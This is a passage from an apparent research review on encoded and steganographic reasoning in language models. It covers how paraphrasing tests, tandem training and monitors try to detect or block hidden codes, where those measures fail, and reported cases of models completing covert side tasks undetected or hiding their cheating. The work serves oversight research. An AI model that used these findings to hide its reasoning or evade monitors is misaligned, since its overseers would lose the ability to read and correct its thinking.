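Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can use a hidden reasoning step. They trained GPT-3.5 to give political answers that matched the user's own leanings, which it had to infer from a puzzle about which president was elected when the user was a certain age. Some versions of the model learned to choose one of 18 harmless introductions according to the election year before answering. They matched the user's views about 80 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for versions that answered directly. Introductions chosen at random gave no benefit, so the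 improvement came from the year encoded in the introduction. But the experiment involved only a single step, with a code supplied by the experimenters, and two of the six training runs failed to learn it properly.

Longer hidden calculations are much harder. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three skills. In steganographic messaging, the model hides values that it receives in the prompt. In plain encoded reasoning, it calculates in an illegible format without trying to look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, it does the calculation inside an answer that appears to be about something else. The calculations are simple and have a running result, such as a sum or the position of a ball under five shuffled cups.

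Schulz and colleagues first gave current models instructions and examples. Several models could send hidden messages accurately without making a monitor suspicious. When the models also had to calculate, they got the first few values right but did no better than chance on the rest. The researchers infer that the models worked out the first values internally and then wrote them down, which is again sending a message.

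Training gave a similar picture. Under reinforcement learning, a Qwen model learned messaging within about a hundred steps, while its steganographic reasoning stalled at 69 percent accuracy on a two-way choice. Supervised training, in which the model imitates worked examples, was more successful, but it took far longer for reasoning than for messaging. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95 percent of the values correctly:

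| Model | Messaging, sums | Reasoning, sums | Messaging, cups | Reasoning, cups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not in 1,400 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not in 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not in 21,000 | 1,900 | not in 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not in 2,000 | – | – |

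When models learned steganographic reasoning, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they did to learn messaging. In five of the eleven pairings they never learned it, although two of those runs stopped after only twice the number of steps allotted to messaging. Schulz and colleagues suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because, in the single forward pass that produces a word, the model has to read its last hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it, and continue a sensible answer on another subject.

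*NEST* (2026) similarly reports that current models could not sustain hidden reasoning on complex math, although Claude Opus 4.5 reached 92 percent accuracy on a simplified counting task. The counting result is hard to interpret, because a model may be able to keep the count internally and use the text only to record it.

Given these findings, the planted tests probably overstate how much hidden reasoning current models could do with the bits that survive rewriting. A capacity of 14 bits per kilobyte means that two models that already share a code could pass a message of that size, not that either could do 14 bits' worth of secret thinking per kilobyte. The tests are still a fair measure of the risk that models will pass each other instructions or, as in the loan summaries, a single fact that decides the outcome.

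The exception was a visible task of trying out different ways to pack weighted items into a knapsack, where models learned steganographic reasoning under all three methods. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to learn it from instructions and examples alone. It encoded all 24 steps of a hidden calculation correctly and gave the right final answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when it had to answer without written steps. In another run, a large Qwen model had the code in its prompt but was rewarded only for the correct final answer. It learned to write out the hidden steps within 30 training steps.

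Schulz and colleagues also changed one hidden value partway through a calculation to test whether the models were reading their own code. In the knapsack runs trained by reinforcement learning, the models carried the error forward, as they would if they depended on the written value. The researchers explain the exception by saying that it hardly matters which packings a model tries, so the choice can carry information.

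That makes the knapsack code a meaning channel. Schulz and colleagues didn't test a rewriter, but a faithful paraphrase would have to report the same packings and so would preserve every hidden step. The codes that were hard to reason in used capital letters, spacing and other formatting, which an aggressive rewriter can at least weaken. In these experiments, hidden reasoning was therefore easiest to learn in the kind of code that paraphrasing is least able to remove. Schulz and colleagues note that AI agents' work is full of similarly arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program. A rewriter could at least replace the names, as long as it did so consistently.

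The difficulty may also be temporary. Because of cost, Schulz and colleagues trained only small and midsized models and tested the strongest models with only instructions and examples. In each kind of test on the knapsack task, the more capable model was the one that succeeded.

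## Tests that retrain a model on paraphrased reasoning

A developer who suspects that a new model has invented its own code doesn't know which code to look for, unlike an experimenter who planted a message. Anthropic, which makes Claude, looks for such codes by training one copy of a model on original chains of thought and another on paraphrases of them. If the original wording carried useful information, the copy trained on paraphrases should score worse.

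In 2022, Ray worried that training could accidentally reinforce such a code. The model might later use it to plan something harmful while its written reasoning looked innocent.

### How the comparison works

Both copies start as the base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. Any code that the finished model picked up during reinforcement learning is therefore new to both.

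Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, gives an example of such a code. The model writes a list with either bullets or numbers, and the choice stores one bit of information that the model uses later in its reasoning. In the original transcripts, the type of list correlates with the reasoning that follows, so the first copy can learn both to write the signal and to act on it. If the rewriter chooses list types independently of that bit, the second copy has no such pattern to learn.

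Each retrained copy then solves new problems without a rewriter, writing in the style it has learned. An alternative is to reword a model's reasoning while the model is working, but the model might then do worse just because the text looks unfamiliar.

### The first test, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Roger published the first test of this kind in 2025, two years after he and Greenblatt planted messages. The test used 10,000 math transcripts with correct answers from an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them in a standard style to remove variations that might carry a code, and with common formatting to make the text easy for the base model to imitate. He discarded both versions of about a tenth of the transcripts because the paraphrase was at least 25 percent longer or shorter than the original.

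On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two copies' accuracy differed by only about 1.4 percentage points, judging by figures Roger gave later. Accuracy was more than 50 points higher with reasoning than without it, so the copies learned something valuable from the transcripts, and paraphrasing preserved nearly all of it.

Roger also checked whether the reasoning helped only because it gave the model more text to compute over. A copy trained to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering did poorly, which suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. Four weaker base models scored much lower overall, but paraphrasing again made little difference.

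Another control deleted words at random, which should disrupt a fragile code. On one of the weaker models, deleting 5 percent of the words lowered the score slightly and deleting 20 percent lowered it much more. Roger calls this ambiguous, since a base model may struggle to learn from damaged text even if it contains no code. That explanation seems more likely than a disrupted code, because the deletions harmed the paraphrases about as much as the originals. If paraphrasing had already removed a code, the deletions should have harmed the originals more.

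In a stricter version, the rewriter received each transcript in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. The copy trained on these paraphrases did slightly worse, but some of the paraphrases may have lost content, because Roger had not removed those whose length changed a lot.

The published examples contain distortions that don't show up in the scores. In one transcript, the model wrote "Let me double-check this computation" after a correct calculation, and the paraphrase added "This is wrong" before it. The same paraphrase gave the sine of 30 degrees as "about" one half, when it is exactly that. A copy trained on the paraphrases also learned to reject correct work. It found the correct coordinates for an angle, said they were wrong and tried something else. These distortions did little harm to accuracy on MATH, but a monitor reading the paraphrases would see the model admit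 to mistakes it hadn't made.

### Tests on later models

Anthropic made the comparison part of its safety testing. It reported a run on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and one on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners, describes another run in April.

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Transcripts | Rewriter | Test | Scores of the two copies |
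|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MATH | About 1.4 points apart |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11,000 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2025 | Very similar |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, new instructions | AIME 2025 | Very similar |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 9,000 | Claude Sonnet 4, same as for Opus 4.6 | Internal math benchmark | Very similar |

AIME is a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. In the last three runs, each copy answered every question 16 times.

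Anthropic changed the rewriter for Opus 4.6 because the earlier one more often repeated large chunks of the text it was supposed to paraphrase. The first two runs therefore left more of the original wording in place, so their results are weaker evidence than those of the later runs.

Anthropic concludes from the similar scores that most of the information Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on math tasks is likely understandable to people, and adds that the reasoning looked consistently readable. It reaches the same conclusion about Mythos Preview.

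All four runs used reasoning from a checkpoint earlier than the released model. For the three later models, Anthropic explains that the test takes a lot of resources. It expects any encoded reasoning to develop gradually, and the checkpoints for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came after most of the reinforcement learning. Gradual development is a reasonable assumption, but the runs did not test the final part of training.

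Anthropic has a second reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 encodes its reasoning. Skaf and colleagues showed that models can learn to do this when training penalizes what they write, and Anthropic tried to avoid such pressure. The reasoning mistakenly affected the reward in less than 0.01 percent of training episodes, mostly late in training. The argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic acknowledges that it inadvertently influenced that model's reasoning during training.

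It is unclear whether Anthropic has continued these tests. The table of contents of its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) lists no section on ruling out encoded content, though it lists several tests of how well a monitor can use the model's reasoning and how well the model can control what it writes there. Anthropic describes the reasoning of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon, which makes a new comparison more desirable. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported any evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

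### Two explanations for either result

Anwar and colleagues argue that the test can't support a firm conclusion whichever way it comes out. Their argument has five steps:

1. The test treats a lower score for the second copy as evidence of a code, and similar scores as evidence that there was no useful code.
2. This works only if the rewriter destroys any code and preserves the rest of the reasoning.
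3. If the code is in the meaning, no rewriter can do both.
4. If the code is in the wording, a rewriter could do both in principle, but neither of the two they tried on loan summaries managed it.
5. Each result therefore has an innocent explanation and a worrying one.

| Result | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores | There was no useful code | The code survived the paraphrase, and both copies learned it |
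| Lower score after paraphrasing | The paraphrase damaged the content or was harder to learn from | The paraphrase removed a useful code |

A model retrained on paraphrased reasoning could quite plausibly score lower because the paraphrasing removed a helpful habit, such as pausing to check a result, even if it removed nothing hidden. *Style over Substance* (2025) found that models trained on reasoning transcripts benefit from the transcripts' stylistic patterns, even when some of these patterns lead to wrong answers.

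It can be hard to choose between the explanations, as with Roger's chunked paraphrases. A rewriter that handles a whole transcript at once might translate a code consistently, for example by turning every numbered list into bullets and every bulleted list into dashes. The second copy could then learn the translated code. Rewriting in separate chunks makes this less likely, so the slightly lower score could mean that chunking broke a code that had survived the ordinary paraphrase. It could also mean that the unfiltered paraphrases had lost useful steps.

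A third possible explanation for similar scores is that the finished model uses a code that neither copy learned from about 10,000 transcripts. Schulz and colleagues found that hidden reasoning is hard to learn even from worked examples. But if the finished model depended on such a code, the first copy should score well below it. Anthropic made this comparison for Opus 4.5 and found only a small drop, which it thinks may have come from removing everything except the final answer from the text after the reasoning.

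A code could also have helped the original model discover good strategies that it then stated openly. The second copy could learn these strategies from the paraphrases and do well without the code. Roger acknowledges this possibility and notes that the code would then be useful for learning but unnecessary afterward.

Similar scores don't prove that a model uses no code, since a code could survive the paraphrasing, but the two explanations aren't necessarily equally likely. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model uses a code, and expects similar scores 95 percent of the time if it doesn't. If the test would miss half of all codes, similar scores lower that chance to about 5.5 percent. If it would miss nine tenths, the chance falls only to about 9.5 percent. The test's value therefore depends on how often the rewriter leaves a code intact, which nobody has measured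 for codes that models develop on their own.

Damage to the content also would not explain similar scores, because it would make them differ. Damage could go unnoticed only if the paraphrases otherwise helped the second copy, perhaps by being more uniform and so easier to learn. Every published run on Claude produced similar scores, so damage is less of a concern for these results than codes that survive paraphrasing.

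As an alternative, Anwar and colleagues recommend measuring the steganographic gap. On their six loan-summary codes, the sentinel, the trusted model that lacked the code, was 27 to 52 percentage points less accurate than the decoder. The measure therefore detected all six codes, including the two that hid information in the text's meaning. But style can distort this measure too. On the code that used capital and small letters, the sentinel was right only 48 percent of the time, partly because the summaries looked unlike those it had trained on. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 percent.

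### How large could a hidden effect be?

When a commenter raised the problem of surviving codes, Roger replied that even a partial paraphrase limits how much a code could contribute. Let E be the number of percentage points that the code adds to the model's score, s the share of this benefit that paraphrasing destroys, and g the observed gap between the two copies. Then

E = g / s

Roger looked at the paraphrases and thought they broke at least 20 percent of any link between wording and later reasoning. If so, a gap of 1.4 points means the code could add at most 7 points (1.4 / 0.2), less than a seventh of the 50 or more points that the model gains by reasoning. Roger added that a gap of about 5 points on a future model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, a code could then add up to 25 points, perhaps half of the benefit of reasoning.

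The bound answers part of the objection because it doesn't require a perfect rewriter. But it depends heavily on the 20 percent figure, which is a judgment about the text as a whole. A code may use only one feature of the text, which the rewriter may happen to copy.

The loan summaries allow a rough check, because the milder rewriter there used instructions adapted from Roger's. It removed at least a fifth of the decoder's advantage over guessing for only two of the six codes. It removed none for the code in capital letters and about 8 percent for the code in lists. If paraphrasing destroyed only 8 percent of a code's benefit, a 1.4-point gap would be consistent with a total benefit of 17.5 points. If it destroyed none, the gap would put no upper limit on the benefit.

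Across the four codes in wording, though, the average reduction was 35 percent. Roger's assumption is therefore reasonable for a code spread over many features of the text but unsafe for one that depends on a single feature. One might expect a code that emerges gradually in training to be the spread-out kind. The check is also indirect, because a different model did the rewriting and the texts were not math.

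The bound also assumes that destroying a fifth of the code removes a fifth of its benefit. A model that repeats each hidden bit several times could lose some of the copies without making more mistakes. The observed gap would then understate the code's benefit.

Random variation adds more uncertainty. Roger's scores came from 1,500 answers. If a copy is right about 80 percent of the time and the answers are independent, the difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 3 points. A true gap of 4.4 points would then be compatible with the observed 1.4, and the bound would rise from 7 to 22 points. The AIME tests had fewer answers. If they used all 30 problems from the year's two exams, 16 attempts at each would give 480 answers and a margin of about 5 points at the same accuracy. A test of that size could easily miss the gap that Roger would find very concerning. Using the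 same problems for both copies should make the comparison somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, but differences between training runs would make it less precise.

Roger notes that a small amount of visible reasoning may provide most of the benefit, with the rest adding little. A code that raises the score by only 7 points could then make up much more than a seventh of the model's reasoning. For safety, the amount of thinking a model can hide matters more than the points it gains on a math test.

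Even with these weaknesses, the bound makes it unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of its mathematical reasoning in a code that rewording disrupts. The model could still have done a smaller share of its reasoning that way, and the bound doesn't apply to codes carried by the text's meaning. Roger suspected that current models did as little reasoning in codes of the second kind as in the first, but this was a guess.

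### Beyond math transcripts

All the published runs used math, and the three later ones excluded transcripts in which the model used tools. Math is convenient because answers are easy to grade and reasoning improves them greatly. But a model has little reason to conceal how it solves an equation. If it uses coded language only when it has something to hide, these transcripts would not contain any.

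The model that produced Roger's transcripts also had a relatively generous limit on the length of its reasoning, which its developers could control. A tight limit would encourage it to pack more information into each word. Roger thinks the result mostly rules out the idea that mild pressure on length produces a lot of hidden reasoning because English is so inefficient, but agreed that repeating the test with shorter reasoning would be interesting.

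Other tests of the same models suggest why math may be a poor guide. In SHADE-Arena, an agent receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and must complete both while a monitor reads its work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the side task without detection in 18 percent of attempts. Against a stronger monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4 to 5 percent. Anthropic attributes these successes to reasoning that stayed on the main task and didn't mention the side task.

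The model may have planned the side task in a code, or it may have done the necessary thinking without writing it down. The paraphrase tests can't show which, because they included no tasks of this kind. Anthropic similarly warns that although Mythos Preview probably doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5.1, is among the most capable it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning.

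A paraphrase can only change what a model has written. Sheffield and colleagues find that opaque serial depth, the amount of step-by-step computation between one readable word and the next, has grown slowly in models with public weights and mostly follows the number of layers. Some proposed designs would increase it greatly by letting a model pass internal states forward without turning them into words. Such a model could do its important reasoning in those states while writing ordinary English that survives any paraphrase. Sheffield and colleagues add that a conventional model trained on its output might inherit skills that it couldn't have developed under monitoring, including steganography.

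## Experiments that reword reasoning while the model is using it

In these experiments, a model writes part of its reasoning, another model rewords that part, and the first model has to continue from the reworded text. Unlike a model retrained on thousands of paraphrases, it has had no chance to adapt to the rewording. A developer who wanted to block hidden reasoning in a deployed model would use the same arrangement, so its effect on accuracy matters for practical use as well as for detecting codes.

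### The first test

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from school science to algebra. Its chains of thought averaged four sentences. A second model reworded the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. Each time, the chat model continued from the reworded text, finished the reasoning and answered. The second model was not shown the question, which made it unlikely to add a solution of its own. Lanham and colleagues included partial chains because the last sentences of a complete chain almost always state the answer, and any paraphrase would pass it on.

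Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost every set after the rewording. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to carry the information behind the model's gains from reasoning. But those gains were mostly small, so the test had little chance of detecting a code hidden in the phrasing except on the algebra problems, where reasoning added 15 percentage points. Reasoning added between 0.8 and 4.4 points on six other sets and lowered the score on the eighth. On the easiest science questions, a code responsible for the entire benefit would have added less than one point.

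The model could also return to its own wording after the reworded opening, so a model with a code could have resumed using it in the next sentence. The paraphrases were imperfect. In one published example, the original ends with the conclusion that light and sound are alike only in that both are waves, but the paraphrase ends with the claim that they "differ in many fundamental ways."

### Rewording longer reasoning

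Newer models write pages of reasoning, and this reasoning affects their results more than it did in older models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition math, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved.

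The researchers cut each chain of thought 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, reworded everything up to the cut, with instructions to keep all the information. The original model then continued from the new text eight times. In other trials, the researchers intervened only at the last step. They added a correct step written by Qwen, a wrong step or a false mathematical statement, or replaced the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia.

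The table shows the share of continuations that reached the right answer on the math problems. The last column shows the length of the reasoning relative to the original, averaged over the five cuts. The R1-Distill models learned to reason by training on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Correct step added at 10% | Reworded at 10% | Reworded at 50% | Reworded at 90% | Change in length after rewording |
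|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% | −22% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.1% | −44% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9% | 91.3% | 90.3% | 91.8% | +331% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 97.3% | −60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8% | 83.2% | 92.4% | 97.1% | −35% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0% | 81.3% | 91.5% | 96.9% | −62% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 90.6% | 94.4% | +238% |
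| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1% | 79.1% | 86.2% | 94.5% | −37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3% | 77.9% | 87.7% | 96.2% | −61% |

Early rewording lowered the scores of six of the nine models by 6 to 19 points, compared with adding one correct step at the same place. The other three lost less than a point, so they are much closer to paraphrase invariance. Size doesn't explain the difference, since one of the three 32-billion-parameter models lost 16 points and the other two lost almost nothing. The six models with larger losses included all five R1-Distill models. A model that learned to reason by imitating one style may depend more on that style, but nine models are too few to establish this.

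For some models, a faithful paraphrase reduced accuracy more than an added error did. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered correctly 98.8 percent of the time after Qwen added a wrong step 10 percent of the way through the reasoning, compared with 81.3 percent after rewording.

von Recum and colleagues say that paraphrasing shortens reasoning, which is true of seven models. Averaged over all nine, however, the reasoning became 28 percent longer. Phi-4's reasoning grew several times longer after every kind of intervention, so paraphrasing was not the particular cause. Nemotron's grew by only 9 percent after the added step, so in its case paraphrasing probably was.

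### The missing doubts

Reasoning models often express doubt as they work, with remarks such as "Wait, is that right?" Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to detect such doubt and found it in 15.3 percent of sentences in undisturbed reasoning. After most interventions, the rate rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences, often because the model had noticed the strange text and gone back to the problem.

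Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 6.8 percent of the reworded sentences expressed doubt, as did 7.6 percent of the sentences the models wrote when they continued. In one published example, the original reasoning raised the possibility of a simpler way to represent a two-digit number, and the paraphrase replaced this with a decision to use a single letter for simplicity. The models apparently continued in the paraphrase's more confident style, and most of them stopped sooner and made more mistakes.

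To test whether doubt helps, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least five of the eight continuations were right. Adding the word raised the share of solved problems by 3 points when the rewording came at the 10 percent cut, but by only 0.2 points at the 90 percent cut. It therefore recovers some of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing, but probably not all of it. On the math problems, early rewording lowered the share of correct continuations by an average of 9.5 points relative to the added step, although that is a different measure on different problems.

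A paraphraser told to preserve every expression of doubt would be a better test than adding "Wait", which prompts a model to check its work whether or not an earlier paraphrase removed expressions of doubt. "Wait" helped most after a digression onto an unrelated topic, where it raised the share of solved problems by 20.5 percentage points.

### What a drop in accuracy means

As in the retraining tests, a drop in accuracy could come from a broken code, lost content or unfamiliar text.

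Roger, who ran the first retraining test on Claude, found that an unfamiliar format alone can reduce a model's accuracy. In an exploratory experiment, he asked a model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, which would have let a rewriter paraphrase them one at a time. Accuracy on MATH fell by 7 percent even though he didn't paraphrase anything. If he had started by paraphrasing the blocks, he might have mistaken the effect of the format for a sign of hidden reasoning.

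von Recum and colleagues checked for lost content by having GPT-5.1 compare 100 original and reworded chains from each subject. It judged 93 percent of the math paraphrases to be logically equivalent to the originals, along with 98 percent in science and 92 percent in logic. If every faulty math paraphrase had turned a right answer into a wrong one, accuracy would have fallen by about 7 points. Five models lost between 11 and 19, so errors of the kind GPT-5.1 could spot are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

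In these experiments, the effects of unfamiliar style and lost content are hard to separate. "Wait, is that right?" is partly a habit of speech, but it also marks the preceding step as uncertain. A paraphrase can preserve every equation and still omit that uncertainty, much as the summary of the factory note dropped Okafor's "probably." A judge that checks only for equivalent logical steps won't detect the omission.

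The evidence that models reason in a private code is weak. In one test, von Recum and colleagues stopped a model 30 percent of the way through its reasoning and had a different model continue. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 93.8 percent of the problems when it continued from QwQ's reasoning and 94 percent when it continued from its own. If QwQ's reasoning had contained important results in a private code, it should have been harder for another model to use. The result is only moderately reassuring, because each model had already shown that it could solve these problems and may have started over.

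The timing of the damage also fits a change of style better than a loss of hidden information. If a model stored more and more hidden notes as it reasoned, late rewording should do the most damage, but it did the least. Rewording 10 percent of the way through leaves the model with none of its own writing to imitate and most of the problem still to solve. However, a model near the end of its reasoning may already have stated the answer openly, in which case losing its hidden notes would no longer matter.

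von Recum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. In later layers these could tell reworded reasoning from the original with 99.6 percent accuracy. The models therefore represent the two kinds of text differently, as one would expect with or without a code.

A more conclusive experiment would need several controls:

- To measure the cost of interruption, divide the reasoning in the same way and hand it back unchanged.
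- To measure the effect of style, compare an ordinary paraphrase with one that imitates the model's own manner, including its doubts.
- To check for lost content, give both versions to an unrelated model of similar ability. If it does as much worse with the paraphrase as the original model does, a private code is an unlikely explanation.
- To confirm that the rewriter can break a code at all, plant one and see whether it survives.

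The retrained copies of Claude may have lost so little performance because they had been trained on paraphrases. Sheffield and colleagues interpret the two sets of results similarly. They think rewording can moderately reduce performance when a model hasn't been trained to handle it, partly because it removes hedging words.

### Keeping a rewriter in place during training

A developer could also give a model practice by using a rewriter throughout its training. In the version Schulz describes, the rewriter is frozen, meaning training doesn't change it. Suppose a model that earns rewards for brevity starts using a private shorthand. If the rewriter misunderstands the shorthand, the reworded reasoning loses a step and the model gets the answer wrong. Because training reinforces reasoning that leads to right answers, it should favor text the rewriter can follow. The developer doesn't have to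 define legibility or penalize particular words.

Rewording a model's reasoning pushes the model toward text that the rewriter can interpret, but only when the rewriter makes mistakes. A cautious rewriter may copy unfamiliar terms unchanged, in which case the model is not penalized for using them. Text that the rewriter can interpret may also be unreadable to people, because a strong language model may be able to follow reasoning that is too dense for them.

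Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, proposed dividing the work of answering a question among three models. A reasoner reads the question and writes a chain of thought. A frozen paraphraser rewords it in several ways. A presenter then reads the question and one of the reworded versions and writes the answer. The reasoner and the presenter both learn from the quality of the answer. Schulz calls the reasoner the mind and the presenter the mask. Earlier names for them were the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the face.

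The separate presenter addresses a problem that paraphrasing alone doesn't. Companies train their models to give acceptable answers, and this training can also affect the reasoning when the same network writes both. Schulz cites work by Marks and colleagues in which penalizing a model for mentioning cheating in its answers also made it mention cheating less in its reasoning, though it kept cheating. In Kokotajlo's design, a developer can train the presenter to be tactful without directly training the reasoner to be tactful.

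The reasoner and the presenter still learn together, so they could develop a code. The paraphraser is supposed to prevent this. The presenter sees only one of several paraphrases, so a code in the wording is useful only if it survives in most of them, but a code in the meaning should survive in all of them.

In *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, the forum user abramdemski raised the separate objection that large AI companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about any worrying results such models might reveal. This objection concerns the companies rather than the method, and it applies to most kinds of monitoring.

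### Codes that pass through the rewriter

The main technical risk is that the model will learn codes that survive the rewriting. According to Schulz, Mathew and colleagues showed in 2024 that two models, given enough training pressure, can learn to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser meant to stop them. Training a model with a rewriter could therefore select for codes the rewriter can't remove.

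Schulz suggests training the model without a rewriter and adding one only in deployment, so that the model has no chance to adapt to it. If the model then performs as well as before, it probably doesn't depend on any hidden code that the rewriter breaks. But a model may perform worse for harmless reasons, as six of the nine open models probably did, so a developer who insisted on no loss of accuracy might have to reject a model that hides nothing.

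If a model develops encoded reasoning without a rewriter, Schulz proposes training it with one rewriter and deploying it with another that is as different as possible. For example, a code that relied on the first rewriter always keeping items in order would fail if the second one rearranged them. Changing rewriters does little against codes carried by the text's meaning, though. A drop in accuracy after the change also wouldn't necessarily be evidence of encoded reasoning, because the model might just have become used to the first rewriter's style.

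Few of these training techniques had been tested when Schulz surveyed them in October 2025, so there is little evidence about how strong either effect would be in a large model.

### Training with a weaker partner

Developers can also reward legible reasoning directly, as DeepSeek did when it trained its models to keep to one language in their reasoning. Schulz warns that using a monitor to penalize all strange text may teach a model to hide its reasoning in text that looks normal.

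Tandem training has a second model use the reasoning instead of judging it. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, paired a stronger "senior" model with a frozen, weaker "junior." The two wrote each solution together, with a virtual coin toss deciding which one wrote each word. Training reinforced solutions that reached the right answer. If the senior wrote something that misled the junior, the solution would probably fail.

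In the main experiment, both models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were grade-school math problems. The senior had learned a special notation that repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets. It used this notation in 99 percent of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 training updates. Its accuracy when working alone fell from 39 to 33 percent, and then somewhat further. The junior's accuracy was 24 percent.

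West and colleagues also trained the senior in the same way without a partner. It kept using the notation in 99 percent of its answers, so the partner caused the change. But its accuracy fell from 40 to 34 percent, which suggests that much of the loss came from the simple training method. Two changes to that method greatly reduced the loss while the notation still disappeared. One made the model learn from failed solutions, and the other gave less weight to the words the junior had written.

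In the original method, the senior learned from whole solutions, including the junior's half, so it could have dropped the notation by imitating the junior, without any pressure to be understood. The notation also disappeared after the second change, which made the junior's words count for less. This makes imitation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

In other pairings, the models worked in different languages. A senior that started in English switched to its partner's language within 50 updates when the partner used German, French or Serbian, and within 80 when the partner used Bulgarian. When neither model had special math training, the senior usually wrote in English for a time, even if neither model had started in English.

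All of this concerned visible jargon. Tandem training could protect against private shorthand better than paraphrasing does, because a junior can't continue from text it doesn't understand, while a paraphraser may be able to copy it. Tandem training offers less protection against steganography, because the junior doesn't change the words the senior has already written, and an innocent-looking choice between "so" and "therefore" won't confuse it. The interruptions would add noise to a code hidden in such choices, but they wouldn't train the senior to stop using it.

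*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against switching between the two partners at the end of each sentence or paragraph during training, because the senior could learn to keep control by never producing the line break that triggers a switch. In testing, where the senior can't learn to do this, the partners took turns writing whole steps. The teams whose senior had trained in tandem did best on all four benchmarks.

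Schulz describes a related proposal by Biddulph that nobody had yet implemented. A model in training begins the reasoning, and a frozen model takes over at a random point and finishes it. Training adjusts only the last step before the handoff. The model can then improve only by writing steps that are useful to the frozen model, which can't learn a new code.

### The cost of frequent rewriting

Sheffield and colleagues' strictest procedure rewords the whole chain of thought after every step, which quickly becomes expensive. If a chain has n steps of L tokens each, the rewriter has to write

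L × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n(n + 1)/2 tokens

If a model reasons in 50 steps of 100 tokens each and the whole chain is reworded after every step, the rewording takes 127,500 tokens, 25.5 times the 5,000 in the original reasoning. Rewording the chain only after every tenth step would take 15,000 tokens, but the model could then reason in a code for ten steps at a time.

The main model also has extra work, because each rewording of the whole chain makes its stored computations (the key-value cache) unusable. In the example, it would have to read up to 127,500 reworded tokens in addition to writing its own 5,000. Reading is faster than writing because a model can process many known tokens at once, but the model and the rewriter still have to wait for each other after every step.

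Rewording only the newest step would take much less computation, because the rewriter would write about 5,000 tokens in total and the cache for the earlier steps would remain valid. The model could still use a code within a step, but it would have to continue from the reworded version afterward. However, the text would change style at every step, as in Roger's marked blocks, and a rewriter that never revisits earlier passages may reword the same term differently.

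For most purposes, then, a developer would reword reasoning selectively. Besides security applications, Sheffield and colleagues mention using a paraphrased model as a trusted monitor of other models. They also recommend sometimes reading the original reasoning, because the paraphraser may remove true information that the model included but didn't need for its task. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, for example, the reworded chains expressed doubt at less than half the usual rate, so someone who read only those chains would have had little reason to suspect that the original model was unsure.

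## Tests of paraphrased training data

The retraining tests on Claude showed that a paraphrase can pass on a skill. In distillation, a developer may also want to keep the paraphrase from passing on a bias or a harmful habit.

### How unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues used the term subliminal learning for what happens when a student model picks up a fondness for cats or owls from a teacher model's number lists. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program first discards any reply that contains something other than numbers, and the student never sees the instruction to love the animal. The student may still mention the animal when answering everyday questions.

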